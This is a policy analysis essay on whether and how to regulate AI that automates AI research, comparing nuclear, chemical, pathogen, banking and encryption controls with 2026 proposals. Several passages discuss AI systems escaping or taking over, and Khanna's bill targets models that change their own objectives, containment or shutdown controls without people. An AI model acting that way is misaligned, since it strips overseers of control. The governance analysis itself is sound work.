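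Some people with no AI model to sell also want AI companies to slow down or pause. In September, the state legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws urged AI companies to slow down (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until security and alignment are much better, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time*). Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and, like Häggström and Lifland, wants more than Anthropic has offered. These people could all be wrong, but a wish to protect Anthropic from competition doesn't explain their views.

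Warnings can also be bad for business. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei was fuelling public hostility to AI, which has contributed to opposition to new data centres. Amodei attributed the hostility to a wider crisis of trust and conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their promises to benefit the world.

Independent evidence sometimes suggests that AI companies overstate what their models can do. Leading models did badly in Epoch AI's October test of invention, and the productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers reported is probably too high. But in the summer, METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold that the company publicly said it had not reached. A company trying to exaggerate its models' power would be unlikely to make the more modest claim.

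Sacks questions METR's independence. METR has criticised Anthropic's methods, which counts against his suspicion, but it depends on Anthropic for access and evidence. A government evaluator with a legal right to the evidence would be a better answer to Sacks than METR's reputation.

The critics have interests too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Ball disclosed in February that he held a small stake in an AI insurance start-up, which could profit from the outside verification he recommends. Buteau reports in *Lessons from Dean W. Ball* that Ball's biography now lists him at OpenAI. Academics can lose standing by taking an intelligence explosion seriously. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that people who raise the idea risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

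Almost everyone with relevant expertise has something to gain or lose, so the charge of self-interest is more useful for designing a rule than for deciding whether to have one. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, let outsiders set the thresholds and place the heaviest duties on the leading developers. They also have to protect evaluators' independence. Ball warns that verification organisations could become less rigorous under industry influence, or join the industry in lobbying for rules that keep new companies out. A law could unintentionally produce the capture that Sacks describes if the companies being tested also choose and pay the testers.

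## Precedents for regulating technologies that enable other dangers

Lawmakers designing a rule for automated AI research could learn from earlier attempts to regulate a technology because of the dangers it enables. Governments have regulated uranium enrichment, the ingredients of chemical weapons, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, nuclear tests, bank borrowing and encryption software for this reason. Some of these efforts worked well, but the attempt to regulate encryption failed badly.

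### Uranium and chemical ingredients

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 4%, and bomb designers want about 90%. An enrichment plant raises the share by removing the other main isotope, uranium-238. The table tracks the 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235 in one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, assuming for simplicity that the plant wastes none of it.

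| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium containing 0.9 kg of it | Unwanted uranium-238 already removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 127 kg | 0% |
| 4% (reactor fuel) | 22.5 kg | 83% |
| 20% | 4.5 kg | 97% |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 1 kg | 100% |

A country that makes ordinary reactor fuel has done most of the enrichment it would need for a bomb. If other governments watched only for finished weapons, they would have very little warning. Reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, poses the same problem because plutonium can also be used in a bomb.

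Governments control these technologies through inspections and export rules. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that a country's nuclear material matches its records, under a system called safeguards. Exporters keep a "trigger list", so named because selling a listed item triggers safeguards, according to a United Nations conference document. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* notes that the first list omitted technology, meaning the knowledge needed to build and run the equipment. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium made with a reactor that Canada had sold it. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules do cover technology.

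The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines appear in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016). Under them, suppliers should sell listed items to a country without nuclear weapons only if safeguards cover all of its peaceful nuclear activities. A buyer of enrichment or reprocessing equipment must meet six further criteria, including full compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Suppliers should also seek a binding promise that an enrichment plant will not enrich uranium above 20%, try to design the plant so that it can't, and avoid giving the buyer the means to copy it.

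An earlier version, in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2003), shows how the group exempted harmless activity. It left out small exports, such as less than 500 kilograms of natural uranium to one country in a year, and reactors designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. Its technology controls exempted published information and "basic scientific research" but covered "development", which included design research and prototypes. By analogy, a university's theoretical work on AI would be exempt, but most research at an AI company would count as development because it is meant to produce a better model.

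Nuclear safeguards have a good record at the sites they cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* found that no country with comprehensive safeguards and a record in good standing had used declared facilities to produce material for weapons. That finding does not cover undeclared facilities, and the Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* notes that several countries pursued secret programmes despite 30 years of efforts to limit access to enrichment. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a black-market network that sold to Iran and North Korea. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) attribute its long success to weak export controls and to the suppliers it recruited, some of them in countries that belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Politics also weakened the rules. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the group exempted India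 in 2008 from the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear activities, even though the group was created in response to India's nuclear test.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same approach to precursors, the chemicals from which people make weapons. A ban on finished weapons alone would let an army stockpile two ingredients and combine them later, even inside a shell in flight. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* closes this gap by covering final-stage precursors wherever the last reaction happens. (The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, enforces the treaty.)

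The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how close they are to a weapon and how much industry uses them. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) gives the example of sulfur mustard, which is in Schedule 1 because it is a weapon with almost no other use. Thiodiglycol, which is important in making sulfur mustard, is in Schedule 2. Thionyl chloride is in Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that industry may produce in large commercial quantities.

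Inspectors concentrate on the most dangerous plants. OPCW (2025) reports that in 2024 they visited 11 of the 28 Schedule 1 facilities but only 137 of the 4,441 plants making other organic chemicals. At those rates, inspectors would visit each Schedule 1 facility about every two and a half years on average, and each of the other plants about every 32 years. The 200 industrial inspections recorded no uncertainties, but more than half ended with a request for more information in future declarations. Of the 807 international transfers large enough to require a declaration, 567 showed discrepancies.

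The convention's main achievement is that eight countries destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared, including more than 70,000 tonnes in the most dangerous category. Its main failure is Syria, which admitted after its first declaration to another production facility, four research facilities and work on six more chemical agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the OPCW's 26 questions about Syria's declarations were still open. As with uranium, inspections worked much better for declared activities than for hidden ones.

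A single entry in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules can cover a whole family of related compounds, and the OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) counts 2,236 scheduled chemicals that countries had declared by the end of 2023. The convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, and its annex notes that the schedules are not a definition, so using an unlisted chemical to poison people is still illegal. An AI law could similarly list activities for inspection and add a broader prohibition. But defining that prohibition by purpose would work poorly, because a company whose research caused a disaster would probably have been trying to build a useful product.

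### Pathogen research and nuclear tests

Some biologists modify viruses to learn how a pandemic might start. A modified virus could escape from the laboratory, and the published method could help someone make a weapon. This combination of direct danger and potential help to attackers makes these experiments the closest of the six cases to the worry about AI research.

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy on risky pathogen research for institutions that receive federal research money. Its strictest category covers experiments that use or might create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, if scientists can reasonably expect one of four outcomes, such as making the pathogen spread more easily between people or cause more severe disease. A federal department must review these proposals before the government funds them.

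A scientist applying this line must predict an experiment's result before doing it. Anthropic's threshold for AI research poses the same difficulty because it depends partly on the progress the company expects. In both cases, the researchers know the most about the likely result and benefit from predicting a mild one.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They missed the deadline. In August 2026 Fist and colleagues described the government as still trying to pause this kind of virology. The episode shows that people who agree that some research is too dangerous can still find it hard to define, but it can't show whether either version of the policy prevents accidents. The main means of enforcement, the loss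 of federal grants, might force a virologist to stop work but would be weak against AI companies, which raise most of their money from investors and customers.

Nuclear test bans set a much simpler limit. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. None of these treaties required countries to give up weapons they already had. The preamble to the 1996 treaty lists "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" among its aims. Military planners are reluctant to rely on an untested new design, so test bans slow improvement.

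Governments conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was signed in 1996. From then until 2017, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced any. Yet the treaty never took legal effect, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several of them, including the United States, have refused. One reason it could work without legal force is that seismometers in other countries can detect the shaking from a nuclear explosion.

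Nuclear test bans restrained newcomers more than the leaders. The United States maintained and modernised its weapons without another explosion by using data from more than 1,000 earlier tests, along with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. A ban on very large AI training runs might have a similar effect, because leading companies could keep improving their existing models with what they had learned from earlier runs. The analogy is otherwise weak. AI research advances through thousands of small experiments, none of which is as necessary as a nuclear test or as easy to detect from abroad.

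### Bank borrowing and encryption

Leverage counted as a risk factor under the earlier test, but regulators limited it directly after the 2008 financial crisis. Older rules required banks to hold capital (their owners' money) in proportion to the estimated risk of each asset. A top-rated mortgage security counted at only a fifth of its value. With a standard requirement of 8%, a bank therefore needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of such securities, and a 2% fall in their value would wipe out that capital.

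In 2010 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, added a cruder limit. A bank must have capital equal to at least 3% of its total exposure, however safe its assets appear. The bank in the example would need $3 instead of $1.60. The new limit gives some protection even when the risk estimates are wrong.

American lawmakers also singled out companies whose failure could damage the whole economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $210 billion, failed in March 2023, and in its own review the Federal Reserve partly blamed looser rules and supervision. Regulators can easily measure a bank's assets, but a threshold based on them can still leave out banks that need stricter supervision.

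The Act also allowed a council of regulators to designate other financial companies as systemically important. The council designated the insurer MetLife in 2014, but a federal judge overturned the decision in 2016 because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to fall into financial distress and had ignored the cost of regulation to the company. A government that designated an AI company as a catastrophic risk without estimating either could face a similar challenge, depending on how lawmakers wrote the statute.

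Banks now have much more capital than in 2007, but nobody can say how many crises this has prevented, and some risky lending has moved to investment funds that bank rules don't cover. That is a respectable record for a rule that limits borrowing, which amplifies other risks but also has many legitimate uses. Regulators could allow those uses because they limited how much banks borrowed instead of banning borrowing.

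American export controls on encryption failed. Until 1996 the law classed encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would use strong encryption to hide their messages from American intelligence agencies. They based the limits on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Companies could easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, but not products with much longer keys.

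A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1997 a graduate student used a network of university computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. By then the government had begun to allow 56-bit keys if companies promised to add a way for officials to recover them. A 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to break as a 40-bit key. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in less than three days.

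US export controls did little to keep strong encryption away from foreigners, who could write their own or buy it from companies outside the United States. President Clinton acknowledged this in his November 1996 order, which moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list but still kept controls on it. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages back into software. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000. Fifteen years later, researchers found that the controls were still making ordinary users less secure, because many websites accepted the weak encryption made for export and attackers could force people's browsers to use it.

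Two features of this failure also apply to automated AI research. The controlled item was software, which people could copy at almost no cost, and the threshold was a fixed number while computers kept improving. The analogy fails on equipment, because a student with a personal computer could write strong encryption but can't train a frontier model.

### Conditions for success

Five conditions seem to help explain these results. The regulator can control something physical that people need, the list of controlled items is short and clear, everyone knows what harm the rule is meant to prevent, the controlled items have few harmless uses, and outsiders can check compliance. The scores in the table are judgements, and other readers might score some items differently.

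| Case | Physical chokepoint | Short, clear list | Known final harm | Few harmless uses | Compliance check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment and reprocessing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, at declared sites | Good, with serious evasion |
| Chemical precursors | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, at declared sites | Good, with serious evasion |
| Pathogen research | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unsettled |
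| Nuclear tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good, without legal force |
| Bank leverage | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Fair |
| Encryption exports | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Poor |
| **Automated AI research** | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Not yet tried |

Six cases can't prove that any condition is necessary, and politics also mattered, since both superpowers wanted fewer countries to have nuclear weapons. But the table suggests that some conditions matter more than others. Encryption controls had one of the clearest lines, a number of bits, and still failed. Bank leverage has many harmless uses and no physical chokepoint, yet the rules limiting it work fairly well, because a bank needs a licence, which gives the regulator a legal chokepoint, and because auditors and examiners can check its accounts. Every regime in the table with a good or fair result has a way to check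 compliance.

Automated AI research meets none of the conditions fully. It probably comes closest to meeting the condition of a physical chokepoint, because the work needs advanced chips in large data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. By this measure, AI chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment.

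Even so, the score is only "partly", for two reasons. The same chips are also used to answer customers' questions and run experiments that people design, so controlling them doesn't single out automated research. And Belfield concedes that the case for chip controls would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. Automated research is meant to produce such improvements, which would let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer and fewer chips. The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb doesn't shrink like this, so nuclear regulators have never had to deal with an activity that steadily weakens the controls on it.

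A short list of what to regulate would be hard to write for the same reasons that automated AI research is hard to define. Compilers, synthetic data and automated searches for better settings all speed up AI research, and new techniques appear every month. The Nuclear Suppliers Group can give precise descriptions of centrifuge parts because centrifuge technology changes slowly. Lawmakers might be able to list a few activities, such as letting agents launch large training runs without approval, but companies could reorganise their work to fall outside the list.

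The harms that automated AI research could cause are only partly understood. Faster research could lead sooner to models that help people make biological weapons, whose effects are well understood. Loss of control is harder to describe, and nobody can say what a rule should prevent if the danger comes from a capability that doesn't exist yet. Bank regulators had a similar problem because they didn't know which assets would cause the next crisis, but they had many past bank failures to study.

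Automated research has many harmless uses. An agent that finds a bug in training code does the same work as one that finds a bug in hospital software, and the better model it helps to build may be useful to millions of people. AI research is therefore like thionyl chloride or bank loans, which have many legitimate uses, and unlike sulfur mustard, which has very few. Regulators have handled such widely used things through reporting, inspection and limits on quantity, and have reserved outright bans for items that hardly anyone needs.

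Compliance is easier to check within one country than between countries. Fist and colleagues think domestic enforcement may already be feasible without new technology, because a government can threaten legal action. A regulator with legal powers could demand logs and question staff. A foreign government would have to rely on intrusive inspections, because tools for remotely checking how data centres use their chips are immature. Syria's incomplete declarations also show that inspectors can do little about activity a government conceals, and a research agent's work is easier to hide than a chemical plant.

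Bank leverage is the closest precedent. Like automated AI research, it is an activity that most people want, that amplifies other dangers and that a few very large companies carry out. But unlike AI companies, banks had published audited accounts for decades before the Basel Committee set its 3% limit, so regulators had a reasonably reliable number to limit. AI companies have only just begun to publish figures on automation, and each uses its own definitions. A fixed limit on research speed would have to wait for reliable figures, but standard reporting could start now.

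### What AI writers infer from these precedents

People who write about AI governance mostly look to nuclear history for precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes as the strongest precedents for binding rules backed by inspections. Belfield proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA and an agreement under which a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its AI regulation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group already makes sales similarly conditional on safeguards.

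Most of these proposals treat chips as the equivalent of uranium. The comparison is reasonable, but it supports controlling computing power whether people or AI systems do the research. An agency that inspected every large data centre would treat a company with 5,000 human researchers the same as a company with none. The nuclear comparison alone therefore doesn't justify a separate category for automated research, and is closer to an argument for a general capability threshold.

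Hatz summarises what critics of the analogy say: nuclear weapons are a single type of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still be useful, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

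In 1946 the United States offered, through the Baruch Plan, to hand nuclear technology to an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. According to one work that Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union believed the plan would make American dominance permanent, and rivals will not accept an AI agreement that preserves one country's lead. The same work also argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. On this view, an international limit on automated research is unlikely while either the United States or China expects to win by continuing.

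Hatz also describes an earlier study by Ord of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies got through the project's security, and Ord infers that even similar security would not stop the main ideas behind powerful AI from reaching rival teams. He therefore rejects plans to delay safety work until just before such systems arrive. His inference about security also poses a difficulty for current company frameworks, in which the most common response to a research threshold is tighter security.

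Fist and colleagues argue that governments often won't enter an arms control agreement until they can verify compliance. The test bans mostly support this. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 150-kiloton limit in 1974 but did not ratify it until 1990, after they had negotiated better ways to measure each other's explosions. If the same holds for AI, slow progress on ways to check compliance will delay any international limit, however alarming the evidence becomes.

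Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments could place independent supervisors inside some AI companies. They cite two American models: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. These precedents fit automated research better than export controls do, because an inspector inside the company could read the agents' logs and ask who had approved their work. But supervision alone would not be enough. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses before it failed, but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

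## Proposals that single out automated AI research

During 2026, American legislators, think tanks and AI companies put forward several proposals for AI that helps build its own successor, a problem that lawmakers drafting the earlier regimes never faced. The mildest proposals would only gather information, while the strictest would ban some systems. Congress has enacted none of them. The strictest proposals do not always rely most on the claim that automation is itself a danger.

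### Inquiry and disclosure

The mildest proposal would place no duty on any company. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, published in November by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, calls for a temporary committee with members from both chambers of Congress. Congress could create the committee at any time, without waiting for a trigger. The proposal treats automated research as a danger in itself, at least in its wording. Its full title includes the phrase "the Danger of Automated AI R&D", and its summary describes a threat to the world serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

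A committee with that name could still conclude that automated research only amplifies other risks. Its influence would depend on the powers Congress gave it. In 2011 Congress promised to vote quickly on any plan from its joint select committee on the budget deficit, but the members never agreed on one.

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, also makes a request only of government. It appeared on 28 July 2026 and had 1,386 signatures at the latest count. The signatories want the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement sets no trigger for using those tools, so it would not slow any company down. The word "pace" suggests that the signatories are worried mostly about speed, but they single out automated development and do not mention progress achieved by hiring people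 or buying chips. Fist and colleagues point out that the statement is general enough to cover many policies.

Two members of Congress, Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Pat Harrigan, responded in August by introducing the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Most of the bill's duties fall on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. CAISI would track how well AI systems conduct AI research on their own and test for this ability directly when it evaluates a model before release.

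Under the bill, federal evaluators could use the government's testing agreements with companies to request internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. A power to request figures is weaker than a duty to supply them, and a company without a testing agreement might not receive a request. But the amount of work done without human review is a good figure to request because it measures delegation, so it would reveal a loss of oversight even if research were no faster than before.

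Whitesides treats automation as a danger in itself, warning that when machines train machines, "small glitches can snowball into major security risks fast". He also says Washington doesn't know how quickly the handover to AI is happening. The bill can respond to both concerns because the same information is useful for each.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a company to report on an internal model that, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate advanced AI research, as Fist and colleagues quote it. The bill specifically includes acceleration that could bring more capable systems much sooner, so it treats automation largely as something that speeds up AI progress.

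The word "unprompted" could make the trigger very narrow. Engineers at AI companies ask their agents to do research, and an agent that does what it was asked has not acted unprompted. If the word instead means working without step-by-step instructions, every leading company probably has something to report already. A court or agency would have to decide which reading applies.

Fist and colleagues would leave disclosure about automation voluntary. They want companies to publish how their use of staff and AI is changing, how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than people, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. They favour legal duties covering risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection, and the documents that set out the values and rules a company trains its models to follow.

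They consider worries about commercial secrecy manageable, so the case for keeping publication of the figures voluntary is not obvious. A company whose figures became alarming would have the strongest reason to stop publishing them. Regulators also can't adjust safeguards to the pace of research if each company decides what to measure.

### Conditional safeguards

Fist and colleagues go further on pacing. Under their conditional version, a company that crossed the threshold for a risky research activity would get incentives to move people and computing power to other work. It could sell more access to its existing models, do research that would make further automation safer, or develop applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

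Part of the attraction is political. Many people oppose pacing because they doubt that automation will speed up AI much. They can accept a rule for a situation they don't expect to arise, and people who do expect it get a rule in advance. This works only if both groups would recognise when a company had crossed the threshold. Fist and colleagues don't supply such a threshold. They leave open whether it should depend on the speed of research or on the kind of capability a company is developing, which would lead to quite different rules. A speed threshold would regulate automation because it accelerates research, while a threshold for, say, letting AI design safety training without review would regulate the delegation as a danger in itself.

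For the period before anyone crosses a threshold, they propose that any policy should meet five criteria:

- target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely
- avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious companies and countries
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse

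The first criterion applies whether automated research is classed as a hazard or an accelerator, because either can lead to serious harm. The third makes most of the near-term programme independent of that classification. Several of the 23 recommendations concern stronger cybersecurity, preparation for epidemics, controls on chip exports and a larger electricity supply. A government might want all of these even if it had never considered automated research. It might also want the recommended budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would advise other agencies on biological, cyber and financial risks.

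In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a law that would require frontier companies to assess risks and submit to outside testing, with some evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block a training run that it considered too risky. These rules don't depend on treating automated research as a separate danger, and all of them could apply to a company whose researchers were entirely human.

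Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, a company that produced a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. A jump in general capability would trigger the wait, but only the model's use in AI research would be restricted. Amodei opposes a general pause, and the company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

A fixed waiting period would have little effect at today's pace but a large one in an intelligence explosion. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to produce the next. Adding 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to eight or nine months at most, and by less if the older models do useful work in the meantime. If automation had cut the cycle to one month, the same wait would lengthen it to three or four. In Ord's terms, the waiting period sets a minimum generation time, so the feedback loop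 could not speed up indefinitely. The wait would also give people a chance to find flaws in a model before it helped train a successor.

If the rule were drafted loosely, a company could avoid the waiting period by improving its models in small steps, none of which counted as "much stronger". A law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

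Amodei's waiting period reflects concerns about both the speed of progress and the delegation of research to AI. It addresses speed by giving defenders time. But it would not apply to a company that made equally fast progress with human researchers alone, and only the risks of delegating research to AI can fully justify that exemption. The waiting period is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has voluntarily promised to wait.

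OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would set a general capability threshold instead of treating automated AI research as its own category. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. A company would have to stop at the same limit whether people or AI systems had done the research, so automation matters only because it would bring the company to the limit sooner.

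The suggested metric was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

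If Kaplan is right, the limit would be a poor substitute for a rule on automated research. Companies use reinforcement learning to teach models to write code and carry out long tasks, so a model could become a much better AI researcher while its perplexity hardly changed. This is a reason to measure research ability directly, though a regulator could do so without declaring automated research a catastrophic risk.

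### Prohibition

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is among the strictest of these proposals, but research automation is only a small part of it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most cognitive domains or tasks, and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold. It covered any system that could match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which arguably includes today's best models.

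The bill would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit their plans before developing a system and obtain approval before releasing it to the public.

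These triggers depend on what a system can do or how much computing went into it, so a company with no research agents would face the same rules as one that uses them. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the aim as stopping the industry from building "machines humans cannot control". Cappelletti's (2026) *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The two he quotes talk about where superintelligence could lead but don't mention who does the research.

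The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" does include a form of self-improvement, a system's ability to modify its own functions. Accounts differ on what would follow. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Either way, self-modification is a poor description of automated AI research. The criterion might cover a coding agent that rewrites some of the software it runs on but never works on AI, and it might miss a model that designs a separate and far more capable successor.

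The pause might also have a loophole because it does not address automation. If companies could keep using their existing models, research agents could continue improving algorithms through experiments that use fewer than 10^25 operations. Better algorithms would gradually make it possible to train models as capable as those the pause now covers without reaching that threshold, so a long pause would need a falling threshold or a separate rule on what research agents may do.

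According to Representative Ro Khanna's summary, his Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) takes these details from a CNBC report of 28 September on the summary. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary.

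Khanna's bill is the proposal that most clearly takes the standalone position. Its summary treats self-improvement as dangerous enough to prohibit even if no one has shown that a particular model could help with a weapon or escape control. Khanna told CNBC that he based the bill on conversations with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, and he speaks of a "civilizational extinction risk".

The ban's scope depends on what "recursively self-improve" means. If the phrase covers only a model that changes itself, the ban leaves the same gap as the Sanders–Casar wording. If it means full automation of AI research, the ban would affect nobody yet. If it covers any model that contributes to its successor, the ban would halt current practice at the leading companies. The bill's supporters could therefore be voting for quite different policies.

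Khanna's bill would create a demanding system of regulation even without its ban on self-improvement. The new agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing them.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Cappelletti said the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January 2027, but unpassed bills expire with the current Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump, who in September repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, could veto any version that passes.

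### What depends on the hazard claim

The table shows how far each proposal relies on automation being a distinct hazard.

| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | How it treats automation | Reliance on the hazard claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint select committee | None | Congress investigates | As a danger | Low |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None | Government supports work on tools for pacing | Mainly as an accelerator | Low |
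| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Federal tracking and testing | CAISI measures research ability and may request figures | As both | Low |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Internal model shows research ability "unprompted" | Company reports it | Mainly as an accelerator | Low |
| Institute for Progress, pacing | Thresholds not yet set | Incentives to move resources to other work | As both | Depends on the threshold |
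| Amodei's waiting period | A much stronger model | Wait before using it to build the next | As both | Moderate |
| OpenAI's limits | General capability | Show adequate safeguards before going further | As an accelerator | None |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, or 10^25 operations | Permanent ban, or a pause | Self-modification as a precursor | Very low |
| Khanna's ban | Recursive self-improvement | Stop until rules and approval exist | As a danger | High |

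Reporting requirements depend little on the claim that automated AI research is its own category of catastrophic risk, because governments would need to know about the research even if it only accelerated other risks. The Sanders–Casar bill imposes far heavier duties but depends on the claim even less, because its sponsors object to the AI system that the research would eventually produce.

Someone who thinks automation only speeds up AI research could still support Amodei's waiting period as a way to gain time, but they would have to explain why a company that made the same advance with human researchers should not also wait. A supporter who also worries about flawed successors can answer that the wait lets people examine a model before it shapes the next one.

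Khanna's ban is much harder to defend on the accelerator view alone. If all the harm came from weapons, cyberattacks or escaped systems, the agency could refuse a licence to any model that posed those dangers and let the research continue. Supporters would need to show either that licensing would come too late or that people would lose control of the research itself. The second argument fits a ban on self-improvement better, and it suggests that such a ban could be lifted only if the company showed that its staff understood what the agents had built.
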